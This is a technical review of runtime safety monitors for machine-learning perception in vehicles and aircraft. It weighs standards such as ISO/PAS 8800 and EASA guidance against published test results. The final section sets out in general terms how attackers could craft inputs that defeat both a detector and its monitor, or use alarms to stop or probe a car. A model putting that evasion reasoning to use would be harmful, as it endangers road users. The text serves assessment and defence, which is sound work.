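The limits in the first requirement are hard to reconcile. If the module classifies the location five times a second, it does so 180,000 times in ten hours. An accuracy of 99 per cent would allow 1,800 errors in that time, while the stricter limit allows one. Perhaps the stricter limit counts only errors that last long enough to affect the car. An assessor would have to ask which reading is intended, because the two describe very different monitors.

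Abbaspour and colleagues call the example a proof of concept. They propose estimating the remaining risk from tests and comparing it with a target, such as one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, one false classification every ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres, so the module would meet that target only if at most one in 1,000 false classifications led to an undesired event.

Scholz and colleagues tested OOD detectors on a much simpler task. Their neural network estimates the position of an electric motor's rotor from two currents and two voltages, and the estimate should stay within three degrees of the true position. They disturbed the inputs in several ways. Ideally, a detector would raise no alarms when the network handled a disturbance well, and more alarms as the estimate got worse.

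None of the four detectors met the criteria for every disturbance. A simple distance measure did best when the sensor signals were scaled or noisy, another did best when they were delayed, and a histogram-based method did best when they had a constant offset, but no detector met the criteria in those cases. Scholz and colleagues conclude that OOD detection alone may not be enough and recommend adding checks elsewhere in the system. The result is discouraging for cameras, because images have far more dimensions than these signals.

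### The BSI stop-sign example

Hawkins applies the specification to a camera system that recognises traffic signs, and uses stop signs for the detailed requirements. Software prepares each image, and an object detector then draws boxes around possible signs and classifies their contents. The results go into a database of tracked objects, which the car uses to decide how to drive.

The example's only runtime monitor is part of image preparation. It might reject images that are too dark or noisy, or that show signs of camera damage, and a rejection could trigger a safe-state mechanism elsewhere in the vehicle. The monitor lets the developer assume that the detector receives only images with certain characteristics, so the safety argument may depend on the monitor. Hawkins sets no detection rate, false-alarm limit or integrity level for it.

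#### From vehicle risk to requirements

The vehicle-level analysis sets a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, though Hawkins does not give the number. Engineers also consider the frame rate, the car's speed and its braking distance. They arrive at three requirements for the machine-learning component:

- It detects a stop sign on the planned path in 95 per cent of the images in which one exists within 80 metres.
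- Where there is no stop sign, it reports one in fewer than 1 per cent of images. (The original wording is ambiguous, but this seems to be the intention.)
- It places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

At ten images a second, a 1 per cent false detection rate would produce one false stop sign detection every ten seconds on average, so the decision software has to combine evidence from several images before it brakes.

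Hawkins then converts these requirements into a minimum mean average precision of 0.90. This score reflects missed signs, false detections and the accuracy of the bounding boxes. The detector must reach 0.90 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, obscured signs and damage.

#### Data and verification

Under one data requirement, the data must include samples of every viable combination of these conditions. The simplified list already produces 1,728 combinations. The team has about 52,000 images of 43 classes of sign. If the images are spread evenly, there are about 30 per combination, which is less than one for each class.

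The images also come from German roads, while the car will drive in Britain. The team removes signs that Britain does not use and adds artificial rain, fog and glare. An OOD monitor trained on these images could accept the artificial rain as normal and still raise alarms in real rain, so its developer would need to test it on images of real rain.

People who did not develop the model create the verification data, which includes difficult combinations such as fog, low light and a partly hidden sign. The selected model meets the required score up to a haze level of 0.5 on the test's scale. Hawkins notes that findings like this might lead engineers to renegotiate the requirements, for example by allowing the system to operate only up to a certain level of fog.

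#### What a fog monitor would have to achieve

Enforcing such a limit requires a monitor that recognises excessive fog. As an invented example, suppose the car may miss one stop sign in 10,000. At one sign in 1,000, the fog is too dense for the detector, which misses half of those signs. Fog alone then causes five misses per 10,000 signs. If the engineers reserve half the permitted misses for other causes, fog may cause only 0.5 misses per 10,000 signs, so the monitor must catch 90 per cent of the misses caused by fog.

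To show this with 95 per cent confidence, the monitor has to catch all of 29 such misses. If the car passes 100 stop signs per 1,000 miles, it has to drive about 580,000 miles to collect that many misses. Using artificial fog is much cheaper, but the developer then has to show that the monitor responds to it as it would to real fog.

The monitor must also be quick. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes gently at 3 m/s² needs about 32 metres to stop. If the sign should be visible to the system from 80 metres, the car has 48 metres, or about 3.4 seconds, to either recognise the sign or detect that it cannot see well enough.

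The monitor's false alarms can push the detector below its required detection rate. Suppose the detector must find the sign in at least 95 per cent of images and finds it in 97 per cent of those it receives, but the monitor wrongly rejects 3 per cent of good images. If rejected images count as missed detections, the overall rate falls to 94.1 per cent.

#### What the assessor would see

Each phase produces documents or other results, which ISO calls work products. Hawkins lists them and applies them mainly to the sign detector. Applied to the fog monitor, the most useful ones might contain the following:

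| Work product | Possible content for a fog monitor |
|---|---|
| Input space definition | The fog level up to which the detector should work |
| AI safety requirements | Required detection rate, false-alarm limit and reaction time |
| Known insufficiencies | The haze level at which the sign detector fails |
| AI system architecture | Where the monitor gets its image and how it triggers the safe state |
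| Dataset requirements and safety analysis | Real and artificial fog on both sides of the limit, with known gaps |
| Verification report | Measured rates against the pass/fail criteria |
| Validation report | Evidence that the complete system responds safely to an alarm |

An assessor can follow a claim from one row to the next. If the known insufficiencies include dense fog but the requirements contain no response to it, the gap is easy to see. It is harder to judge whether 90 per cent is the right detection rate, because that figure depends on the permissible number of missed signs.

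### A monitor written as a formula

Yang and Wang (2025) argue in *Taming Silent Failures* that a formally specified monitor can be a verifiable safety mechanism. In their framework, FAME, engineers use Signal Temporal Logic, a notation for how measured values may change over time, to write a rule about how the system should behave. Software then turns the rule into a small monitoring program. The program checks only the neural network's inputs and outputs, so nobody has to verify the network's internal calculations.

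They tested FAME on a pedestrian detector in the driving simulator CARLA. Under the rule, anything classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead must have a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90 per cent of images. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios. In 100 difficult ones, with rain, glare, fog or partly hidden pedestrians, it caught 29 of the detector's 31 failures. It used less than 0.1 per cent as much processor time as the detector.

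In one scenario, low sun blinded the camera for about 1.5 seconds and a pedestrian vanished from the detector's output for 12 images. The monitor raised an alarm because the person had been close by and had not left the area. The monitor missed two failures, and in both the detector had confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification rather than a failure of the monitor. The distinction helps engineers decide what to repair, but it doesn't change the danger to the pedestrian.

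The monitor is "verifiable" in the sense that formal methods can help show that it follows its rule, but they cannot show that the rule covers every dangerous error. This rule applies to objects that the detector has classified as pedestrians, so it may never be applied to the person in carnival costume if the detector misses them. Yang and Wang acknowledge that FAME cannot protect against "unknown unknowns" that no rule covers. They also distinguish it from OOD detectors, which they say depend on the model and data and give no deterministic guarantee. Their case for FAME therefore does not apply to a learned input monitor.

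Yang and Wang's test supports only a modest coverage claim. The monitor caught 29 of 31 failures, or 93.5 per cent, but at 95 per cent confidence the true rate could be as low as about 81 per cent. On ISO 26262's scale for hardware, this would justify the low grade of 60 per cent but not the medium grade of 90. The test produced no false alarms, but by their own calculation the true false-alarm rate could still be 3.6 per cent of scenarios. If each scenario lasted a minute, that would be about two false alarms an hour.

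Yang and Wang also propose dividing the integrity level between a neural network responsible for a level D function and a simpler monitor developed to, for example, level B. ISO 26262 allows engineers to split a level D requirement between two sufficiently independent elements, each at level B. But the network would still have to reach level B, and Yang and Wang do not show how. To leave the network with no integrity level, the developer would have to build the monitor to level D.

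### Where the component's target comes from

A detection rate of 93.5 per cent is good enough for some vehicles and far too low for others, and the developer needs a target to tell which. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, object that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes this target already exists. They describe the framework, SIFAD, behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks elsewhere. (These are levels of driving automation, unrelated to EASA's.)

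According to Werling and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 relies on the acceptable risk of the whole vehicle having already been divided into error rates for its components, using ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. They say those standards provide no way to do this for Level 3 systems. Under ISO 26262, developers are expected to correct every error they find, but no perception system detects every pedestrian in every combination of conditions. ISO 21448 suggests dividing the vehicle's risk among its components but is vague about how to do it.

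The problem is smaller when a driver supervises the car. In Werling and colleagues' example of lane keeping, a simple limit on steering force prevents the violent movements that no driver could correct, and the driver can handle the gentler errors. Engineers might then accept one lane-keeping failure in 1,000 hours and check that rate in road tests. At Level 3 the driver is not watching, so the perception system and its monitors have to meet much stricter targets.

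SIFAD derives them by measuring the uncertainty of each component and simulating how errors combine in hazardous situations. In a simplified example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times. After allowing for the limited data, the engineers estimate the failure probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ as 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The probability that at least two sensors fail together is:

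p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

Testing only the complete system would take about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate, a hundred times as many encounters. But the calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently. Even a rare common cause of failure would remove much of the benefit, as it would for a network and a monitor that share a camera.

Werling and colleagues build on ISO/PAS 8800, and their objection is more basic than whether FAME counts as a safety mechanism. If a vehicle needs ten times fewer hazardous errors than its detector achieves alone, a monitor that actually catches 93.5 per cent of them is enough, provided the car always reacts correctly. If the monitor catches only the 81 per cent that Yang and Wang's data can support, the reduction is about fivefold. Formal specification cannot determine how large a reduction the vehicle needs.

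The stop-sign example supports the objection. Hawkins explains which factors lead to the requirement of 95 per cent of images, but does not give the permitted number of missed signs or the calculation that links it to the 95 per cent. That may be reasonable in a short illustration, but a developer who left the same gap in a real assurance argument could not show an assessor why a monitor's detection rate was high enough.

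### A successor in preparation

ISO has listed the 2024 specification as due for revision since 10 February 2026. A series of full international standards will replace it. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered projects for *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts, and *Part 2*, on general requirements.

ISO has been working on two companion reports since June 2026. *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* could help developers measure monitors consistently, and the other report will apply ISO/PAS 8800 to automotive use cases. Technical reports do not set requirements, so neither is likely to include a binding detection rate for monitors. The new standards are at the earliest drafting stage, and carmakers still use the 2024 text.

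## Tests of whether monitors catch dangerous errors, 2022 to 2026

ISO/PAS 8800, UL 4600 and EASA's guidance don't specify a detection rate for monitors, so a developer who wants to count a monitor as a safety measure needs test results. Many published tests measure how well a monitor recognises unfamiliar inputs, but a safety argument depends on how many hazardous errors it catches. The two figures can differ widely.

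### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

An unfamiliar input does not always cause an error. A pedestrian detector may well find a person in carnival costume even if its training images contain nothing similar. It can also miss an ordinary pedestrian in good light for no reason visible in the image.

Suppose 30 per cent of the pedestrian detector's hazardous errors come from out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. An OOD detector that flags 95 per cent of those inputs, and nothing else, would catch 0.30 × 0.95 = 28.5 per cent of all hazardous errors. If the pedestrian detector makes one hazardous error every 10,000 hours, about seven of the ten errors expected in 100,000 hours would remain. Even a perfect OOD detector would catch only 30 per cent, half the 60 per cent needed for the lowest grade on ISO 26262's hardware scale.

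The false-alarm figures also differ. If the pedestrian detector handles four in five unfamiliar images correctly, four in five of the alarms that count as correct for the OOD detector stop the car unnecessarily.

Hodge and colleagues recommend requirements that specify a false positive rate at a stated true positive rate. Such a requirement supports a coverage claim only if a true positive means that the monitor caught an error. If it means that the monitor recognised an unfamiliar input, the monitor above meets a 95 per cent true positive requirement and still misses most of the dangerous errors.

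*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) calls error detection "out-of-model-scope" detection. A model's scope is the set of inputs on which its output is correct. A perfect monitor rejects all inputs outside this scope and no others. Each network has its own scope, so retraining a pedestrian detector changes which inputs its monitor has to reject. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) uses the same definition and notes that a network usually gets some images wrong even in its training data.

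This definition also avoids having to decide where the training distribution ends. In one example, Guérin and colleagues brighten a set of test photographs in steps, and the network's accuracy falls from 94 per cent to 80, 55 and then 38. Somebody has to choose the step at which the photographs become OOD, and the choice affects every OOD detector's score. Checking whether the network labelled a photograph correctly doesn't require that choice.

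### A perfect OOD detector

Guérin and colleagues then asked how many errors an ideal OOD detector would catch. They took three standard collections of small images and paired each with nine sets of OOD images. Three sets contained new kinds of object, three had altered brightness, blur or coarse pixels, and three contained deliberate attacks. They tested each pairing on two network designs, for a total of 54 tests. Because they knew which images were OOD, they could simulate a detector that flagged every OOD image and no others.

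The ideal detector caught a median of less than 93 per cent of the network's errors when the out-of-distribution (OOD) images showed new kinds of object. It did worse on altered images and attacks. The errors it missed were all on familiar images. It also rejected many altered images that the network had labelled correctly.

Even 93 per cent is an overstatement, because the figure depends on how many foreign images the test contains. Suppose a network is wrong on 5 per cent of familiar images and on every image of a new kind of object. If half of all images show new objects, a perfect OOD detector catches 95 per cent of the errors. If only one image in 100 shows a new object, which is probably still high for a car on a familiar route, the detector catches 17 per cent.

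Six real monitors also ranked differently on errors caught than on out-of-distribution (OOD) images recognised. A developer who picks the monitor with the best OOD score may therefore not get the one that catches the most errors.

Developers usually fit a monitor to all the training images, including those the network gets wrong, so the monitor learns to accept some errors. Leaving those images out raised one simple monitor's average share of errors caught from 75 to 77 per cent, with almost no increase in false alarms.

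An assessor can use these experiments to reject an argument that rests on an out-of-distribution (OOD) score alone, but the experiments do not provide a coverage figure to use instead. The networks only classified images, so none of their errors endangered anyone, and several monitors used the same internal values or outputs as the network they were checking.

### From errors to accidents

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* proposes three measures for monitors. In their simplest form, each is a share of all test images:

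- Safety gain is the share on which the network is wrong and the monitor raises an alarm.
- Residual hazard is the share on which the network is wrong and the monitor stays silent.
- Availability cost is the share on which the network is right and the monitor raises an alarm.

The share of errors caught follows directly:

share of errors caught = safety gain ÷ (safety gain + residual hazard)

This has the same form as diagnostic coverage, except that it counts every error, harmful or not.

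A first experiment compared two monitors on photographs with altered brightness. One used an autoencoder and caught 57 per cent of the network's errors, but it also rejected 45 per cent of the images the network had labelled correctly. The other used the network's own internal values. It rejected 23 per cent of the wrongly labelled images and the same share of the correctly labelled ones, so it did no better than rejecting images at random.

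The second experiment, which is closer to the running example, uses the CARLA simulator. A car drives down a city street and a pedestrian steps out between parked cars. A neural network detects pedestrians, and an emergency braking system stops the car if one is in its path. The monitor checks the contrast of each image and whether detections are consistent from one image to the next. Any alarm stops the car. The researchers ran the scene 53 times with smoke, sun flare, rain, missing pixels and other disturbances.

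The monitor looked more useful on single images than over whole runs. It caught 76 per cent of the network's errors and raised a false alarm on about one good image in 12. Without the monitor, the car hit the pedestrian in 15 per cent of the runs. The monitor prevented only half of these collisions and cut the time the car spent driving by 80 per cent. Each run lasted 220 images and the first alarm ended the drive, so this rate of false alarms was enough to stop the car early in most runs.

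An assessor would want far more data before accepting even the 50 per cent figure. Fifteen per cent of 53 runs is about eight accidents, of which the monitor prevented about four. At 95 per cent confidence, the true share prevented could be as low as 19 per cent. The simulated car also stopped instantly, unlike a real car, and the researchers chose the mix of disturbances themselves. The result does not support a coverage claim, but it is a good reason to ask any developer for vehicle-level results.

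A third experiment showed that a false alarm can be dangerous. A drone that had lost its position had to choose a place to land, and a monitor rechecked each candidate site in a sharper image. The monitor removed about 80 per cent of the hazard when judged by the unsafe sites it rejected, but about a third when judged by the site the drone finally chose, because it sometimes rejected the only safe site available.

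### The SMIRK braking system

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published a complete safety case for a machine-learning component, with its code and data. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system for rural roads that exists only in a simulator. Radar finds an object ahead, and a neural network decides from the camera image whether it is a pedestrian. An autoencoder then checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. If it does not, SMIRK ignores the detection and does not brake.

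In most designs an alarm makes the vehicle more cautious, but here it cancels an emergency stop. The designers wanted to prevent braking for objects that are not people ("ghost braking"). Their hazard analysis rated a missed pedestrian as more severe than sudden full braking for no reason, but as a case where the driver can still brake to prevent a collision. The driver can do nothing about the sudden braking.

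The safety case allows at most one false detection per 1,000 images for objects within 80 metres. On the verification data the network alone made 2.1, and with the OOD detector the figure fell to 0.15. The safety case therefore fails without the OOD detector, which makes it a safety mechanism. Its side effects appear in the counts of images with objects within 80 metres:

| Test data | False detections, network alone | False detections, with OOD detector | Missed pedestrians, network alone | Missed pedestrians, with OOD detector |
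|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal test, 105,588 images | 444 | 13 | 173 | 193 |
| Independent verification, 158,066 images | 330 | 23 | 210 | 2,972 |

In the internal test, the OOD detector seemed to have almost no downside. Engineers who had not worked on the model then ran the verification with different simulated people, and the OOD detector caused 2,762 additional misses. It made SMIRK miss a pedestrian in nine more images for every false detection it removed.

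Most of those misses were in images of male pedestrians, where misses rose from 54 to 2,600, compared with a rise from 74 to 87 in images of female pedestrians. The verification data contained only three pedestrian models, so the cause may be the appearance of one of them rather than anything about men in general. The autoencoder still treated an ordinary adult as an anomaly. Once SMIRK rejects an object, it keeps ignoring it, so a single wrong rejection can prevent braking for that person.

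The system still met its requirements. Within 50 metres, it missed pedestrians in 3.2 per cent of images, against a limit of 7 per cent. It braked in all 25 simulated encounters and avoided a collision in 23. An assessor could accept this trade-off in a system that assists an attentive driver, but a self-driving car would have nobody to brake when the monitor wrongly rejects the detection of a pedestrian.

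When Borg and colleagues gave the autoencoder the whole image, it detected nightfall and heavy fog but not a strange object on the road, because the background masked the difference the object made. They then gave it only the area around each detected object. At close range it still could not reliably distinguish cylinders from people, so SMIRK switches the check off below 10 metres.

SMIRK comes closer than the other experiments to supporting a coverage claim, because its safety case reports both kinds of error and an independent team measured them. The claim would have to be narrow, though. The OOD detector rejected all the false targets in the verification data, but these were simple shapes such as pyramids, in a simulated landscape containing only what programmers had added. Real roads have dogs, signposts and blowing plastic bags. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that using simple shapes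 in a simulation limits the value of their negative examples.

### Driving in other places

A monitor that works in one city may not work in another. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, using three networks that label every pixel of a street scene with a class such as road, car or person. All three were trained on Cityscapes, a set of images from cities in and near Germany. The monitor compares a network's output for each pixel with that network's typical correct outputs for the same class, and rejects the pixel if the difference is too large.

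The researchers assumed a requirement with two parts. The error measure, which is one minus the overlap between predicted and true areas, must not exceed 15 per cent, and the monitor must leave at least half of the pixels in use. They then counted how many pixels each network could keep while meeting the error limit:

| Evaluation images | Pixels kept at the 15% error limit | Networks that meet the requirement |
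|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, new German cities | 98 to 99% | 3 of 3 |
| KITTI-360, Karlsruhe, larger set | 62 to 98% | 3 of 3 |
| KITTI-360, Karlsruhe, smaller set | 46 to 93% | 2 of 3 |
| A2D2, south-eastern Germany | Under 1 to 43% | 0 of 3 |
| BDD100K, United States | Under 1% | 0 of 3 |
| BDD100K, Israel | Under 1% | 0 of 3 |

On the American images, the monitor had to discard more than 99 per cent of the pixels to bring the error down to the limit. Both the networks and the monitor performed worse on these images. A standard score for how well a monitor separates right from wrong outputs runs from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect separation). The monitor scored 0.88 or 0.89 on the new German cities and between 0.61 and 0.73 on the American images. With one network, making the monitor stricter increased the error on several sets, because it removed correct pixels before wrong ones.

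A safety argument that multiplies the network's error rate by the monitor's miss rate assumes that the miss rate stays constant when the error rate rises. Here both rose together, which is unsurprising for a monitor that works only from the network's own output. Assessors should look for this kind of dependence.

Some of the decline comes from how the datasets were recorded and labelled. Not all the BDD100K cameras face forward, and A2D2 divides some classes more finely, so some of its "errors" may be differences in labelling. Henriksson and colleagues call the comparison unfair for such reasons. However, the comparison also favours the monitor, because they tried 60 thresholds on each image separately. This shows the best the monitor could do, but a car on the road could not choose the best threshold for each image because it has no correct labels to check against.

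The study does not distinguish missing a person from misplacing a kerb, so it gives no rate for hazardous errors. It reports no confidence intervals, and its 15 per cent limit is only an illustration. An assessor could accept the method in a supporting role, for example to show that a network trained in Germany needs more data before the manufacturer adds American streets to the ODD. Henriksson and colleagues find it easier to recognise a whole collection of images as unfamiliar than to judge a single image.

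### Looking for people below an air taxi

The German Aerospace Center tested monitors in flight, as Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) describe in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*. An air taxi must not land if somebody is standing on the landing pad, so the team fitted a six-rotor drone with a downward camera and a neural network to detect people. They designed the monitors with EASA's objectives for input monitoring in mind. The team flew 12 flights near Cochstedt in October 2022, using mannequins in place of people.

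The network's operational design domain covered heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres a second and camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical. One monitor used data from the flight controller to check these limits and the drone's position. Another measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and number of edges. The system treated a detection as trustworthy only if neither monitor flagged a problem.

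The researchers labelled 587 of the 6,993 recorded images by hand. Across all flights, the network detected 51 per cent of the people in the images, and 74 per cent of its detections were correct. When the researchers afterwards removed the images taken outside the ODD, these figures rose to 87 and 96 per cent.

This shows that the limits were sensibly placed. The published figures also give a lower bound on how many misses the ODD monitor would catch. The images contained 684 labelled people, of whom the network found about 349 and missed about 335. Since it found 87 per cent of those inside the ODD, at most about 401 were inside, and it missed at most about 52 of them. So at least 283 of the 335 misses, or more than 80 per cent, were in images that an ODD monitor would have rejected.

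That is weaker evidence for a coverage claim than it looks, because six of the 12 flights left the ODD on purpose, by flying too high, too low, too fast or with a tilted camera. An air taxi in service would rarely do so. If only 5 per cent of the people appeared in images from outside the ODD, and the network missed every one of them, those misses would make up 29 per cent of all misses. The rest would happen inside the ODD, where this monitor raises no alarm.

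An assessor could reasonably treat the ODD monitor as a safety mechanism against leaving the ODD, because it uses different sensors from the network and its rules are simple enough to verify. The evidence that it catches errors in general is less complete. Torens and colleagues do not report confidence intervals or how often the network worked well on images outside the ODD, which would give the false-alarm rate. The network and both monitors also shared one computer on the drone, and the researchers say they did not address hardware independence.

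The image monitor had a smaller test. For the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to blur the picture. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, but the edge measure never rose above 0.01 with the tape or fell below 0.1 without it, so a threshold between those values would have separated these images perfectly. This was one flight with one kind of blur, and the researchers conclude only that such detection "might be feasible". The monitor could support a claim about a badly obscured lens after more tests, including some with thinner dirt and raindrops.

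In *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, Torens, Gupta and colleagues address the more mundane risk that somebody copies the limits into the monitor incorrectly. Their software turns a structured description of the ODD into monitoring rules, which they checked on logs from the Cochstedt flights and from a flight simulator. Such checks can show that a monitor enforces the stated limits, but not that the limits separate good outputs from bad ones. Some limits are also hard to measure. A designer can write "cobblestones" into an ODD, for example, but a sensor may not be able to tell them from concrete.

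### Three monitors for a runway detector

In April 2026, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* compared three kinds of monitor on one task, finding the runway in an image taken during landing:

- The ODD monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude against the permitted approach.
- The OOD monitor checks the same four image properties as the German drone, and rejects an image if any of them is extreme by the standards of the training data.
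- The error monitor compares the network's internal values with those from its correct detections in training.

The researchers tested them on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had never seen. The network was wrong on 20.2 per cent of the images. The percentages below follow from the published safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost:

| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct images rejected | Accepted images that are wrong |
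|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Error monitor | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

The OOD monitor rejected 19 per cent of all images and caught 20 per cent of the errors. Rejecting 19 per cent of the images at random would have caught about 19 per cent of the errors. The monitor therefore contributed almost nothing on ordinary images, although its safety gain seems to compare reasonably well with those of the other two monitors.

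Together the monitors caught nearly half of the errors, but they also discarded two in five good images. A pilot who used the system only when it raised no alarm would get a wrong answer 17.7 per cent of the time, down from 20.2 per cent without the monitors. Discarding good images should count somewhat less against the ODD monitor, because the system should not use an image from outside the permitted approach, even if the network finds the runway.

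EASA's separate checks on inputs, outputs and confidence raised the question of how far such monitors overlap. These three together caught 48 per cent of errors. Fully independent monitors would have caught 51 per cent, so there was little wasteful overlap. Combining three weak monitors can catch more errors, but it also produces more false alarms.

The researchers then damaged the images with brightness changes, blur, fog and noise at three levels of severity. The OOD monitor caught every error in several of these tests, but mostly by rejecting every image. With severe blur, it rejected even the 38 per cent of images that the network still got right. That may be acceptable for a rare camera fault. Light fog is a harder case because it is common and the network still performs fairly well in it. In light fog, the monitor caught 37 per cent of the errors and rejected 41 per cent of the images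 the network got right, slightly worse than chance.

The error monitor had the opposite weakness. It was the most efficient of the three on ordinary images, but under severe noise the network was wrong on 82 per cent of images and the monitor caught only 6 per cent of those errors. The noise disturbed both the network's output and the internal values that the monitor relies on. The researchers therefore recommend filtering out clearly abnormal images first and using the error monitor on the rest.

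The 48 per cent figure is below the low grade on the hardware scale, and it does not separate hazardous errors from others. The study counts an image as wrong if the predicted box overlaps the true runway by less than 70 per cent, so a slightly displaced box and a missed runway count equally. It gives no confidence intervals, and the 2,212 images are not independent, because many show the same runway. The researchers judge the loss of availability too great for safety-critical use. On this evidence, the OOD and error monitors could have only a supporting role, such as selecting images for later study. The ODD monitor could still be a safety mechanism for enforcing the approach limits, but it would get no credit for catching errors that the network makes within those limits.

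## Deliberate attacks: what the three documents ask and what they leave out

In an evasion attack, someone deliberately alters an input to make a machine-learning component give a wrong output, such as failing to detect a pedestrian. Unlike fog, blur or camera noise, an attacker can adapt to the monitor. Most published tests of monitors provide little evidence about such attacks because nobody chose the images to get past the monitor. EASA's guidance has specific objectives on attacks, UL 4600 covers security in general terms, and ISO/PAS 8800 has no heading for it.

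### Why measured coverage does not carry over to attacks

Diagnostic coverage is an average over the errors that happen to occur. As an invented example, suppose the pedestrian detector's hazardous errors occur on three kinds of image:

| Kind of image | Share of natural errors | Share the monitor catches |
|---|---|---|
| Dark or blurred | 70% | 99% |
| Unusual clothing | 20% | 90% |
| Clear and ordinary | 10% | 27% |

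The overall coverage is 90 per cent. If an attacker causes errors only on clear, ordinary images, coverage falls to 27 per cent. If the attacker can also choose among those images, the monitor may catch almost nothing. The monitor is the same in all three cases, and the 90 per cent figure was correct for the conditions in which the developer measured it.

More test drives would not solve this. The 29 errors that can support a claim of 90 per cent coverage must be a fair sample of the errors that will occur later, but an attacker looks for errors the monitor misses. Raising the coverage helps only a little. Suppose an attacker knows many ways to make the detector fail and tries them in random order on a copy of the software. At 90 per cent coverage, 22 tries give the attacker a 90 per cent chance of finding one that the monitor misses. At 99 per cent coverage, the same chance takes about 230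 tries, which is still very little work for a computer.

A successful attack can also work on every car that runs the same software. If 1,000 cars each drive eight hours a day, their detectors make one hazardous error per 10,000 hours, and their monitors catch 90 per cent of those errors, the fleet has one unflagged hazardous error about every 12 days. An attacker could then alter a roadside object so that both the detector and the monitor fail there. If 200 of the cars pass it each day and one in 20 meets a pedestrian there, the fleet has ten unflagged hazardous errors a day, 125 times as many as without the attack.

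Security researchers have repeatedly found that detectors that catch most altered inputs can fail badly when an attacker knows about them. The problem extends beyond digital images. In its technical journal, the instrument maker HORIBA describes research in which physical-world attacks on lane detection remained effective against various defences.

Attackers may also want the monitor to raise an alarm. If every alarm stops the car, anyone who can make an ordinary scene look unfamiliar to the monitor can stop the car anywhere, including in fast traffic. Coverage figures don't count false alarms, so a monitor could score well and still create this weakness. In SMIRK, the simulated braking system, an alarm cancels the emergency stop. An attacker could therefore prevent the stop by making a real pedestrian look unfamiliar to the autoencoder, without having to fool the pedestrian detector.

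### EASA's three objectives on information security

Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper keeps the two information security objectives from Issue 01 and adds a third. For the identification of risks under IS-01, EASA suggests that the applicant consider three kinds of attack:

- In an evasion attack, the attacker looks for "small perturbations leading to large modification of its outputs".
- In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters data to change the algorithm's behaviour "in a chosen direction".
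- In an oracle attack, the attacker sends crafted inputs to a model and studies the outputs, often to prepare one of the other attacks.

All three kinds of attack can affect a monitor as well as the network it watches. A learned out-of-distribution (OOD) detector fitted to poisoned images may accept the attacker's images as normal. Oracle attacks can use the monitor's alarms, since these are outputs too. If a car brakes whenever its monitor raises an alarm, an attacker at the roadside can see which inputs the monitor rejects.

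For objective IS-02, on reducing these risks, the anticipated means of compliance (MOC) refer to a list of machine-learning controls that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published in 2021. EASA notes that some of these controls match its learning assurance objectives, so an applicant may already have done part of the work.

Under the new objective, IS-03, the applicant verifies that the security controls reduce the risks to an acceptable level, taking the specific threat into account. For poisoning, EASA gives the example of STRIP, a technique that looks for signs of a poisoned model. STRIP was designed to check inputs during operation, which makes it a kind of runtime input monitor, but EASA suggests using it before the model enters service. For evasion, EASA refers applicants to MOC LM-13-1, which includes adversarial cases in robustness tests of the trained model.

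#### Testing the network and the monitor separately

A learned OOD detector is a trained model, so LM-13 should apply to it as well as to the network. But an applicant could test each model separately, get good results, and still miss the most dangerous inputs, which are those designed to defeat both models at once. Suppose engineers make 1,000 images designed to defeat the runway network, and the monitor flags 950 of them. They make another 1,000 designed to defeat the monitor, and the network finds the runway in 950. An informed attacker would try to defeat both models with the same image, and none of the 2,000 images was designed to do that.

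The same problem affects the evidence that the network and the monitor fail independently. An attacker who finds an input that defeats both makes them fail together on every approach where that input appears. Tests may have shown no correlation between their failures only because nobody was trying to cause them.

Using different sensors makes an attack harder. One altered object can make both a camera-based system and a learned monitor fail if they use the same image. With a satellite position check, the attacker must also mislead the navigation receiver. This is a good reason to put a conventional check outside the AI/ML constituent, although satellite signals can also be forged.

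#### What EASA expects when defences fail

EASA writes that there are "no commonly recognised protection measures" proved effective in all cases, and that an AI application's protection may degrade faster than that of ordinary aviation technology. So a monitor that withstood every known attack at certification could fail a year later, even if the aircraft hasn't changed. EASA therefore asks for systems that are resilient and can fail "safely and securely" under unforeseen threats.

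The monitor and conventional backup described under SRM-01 and SRM-02 cannot make up for gaps in information security. The applicant therefore has to analyse evasion attacks on the runway network before arguing that the backup limits the harm if an attack succeeds.

EASA's objectives build on existing aviation security rules. In 2020 EASA added security objectives to the certification specifications for large aircraft and rotorcraft, with guidance in AMC 20-42. These concern threats such as "intentional unauthorised electronic interaction" with systems on board or on the ground. A pattern painted beside a runway would hardly count as an electronic interaction in the ordinary sense. IS-01 is more useful here because its description of evasion covers any attack through the algorithm's inputs.

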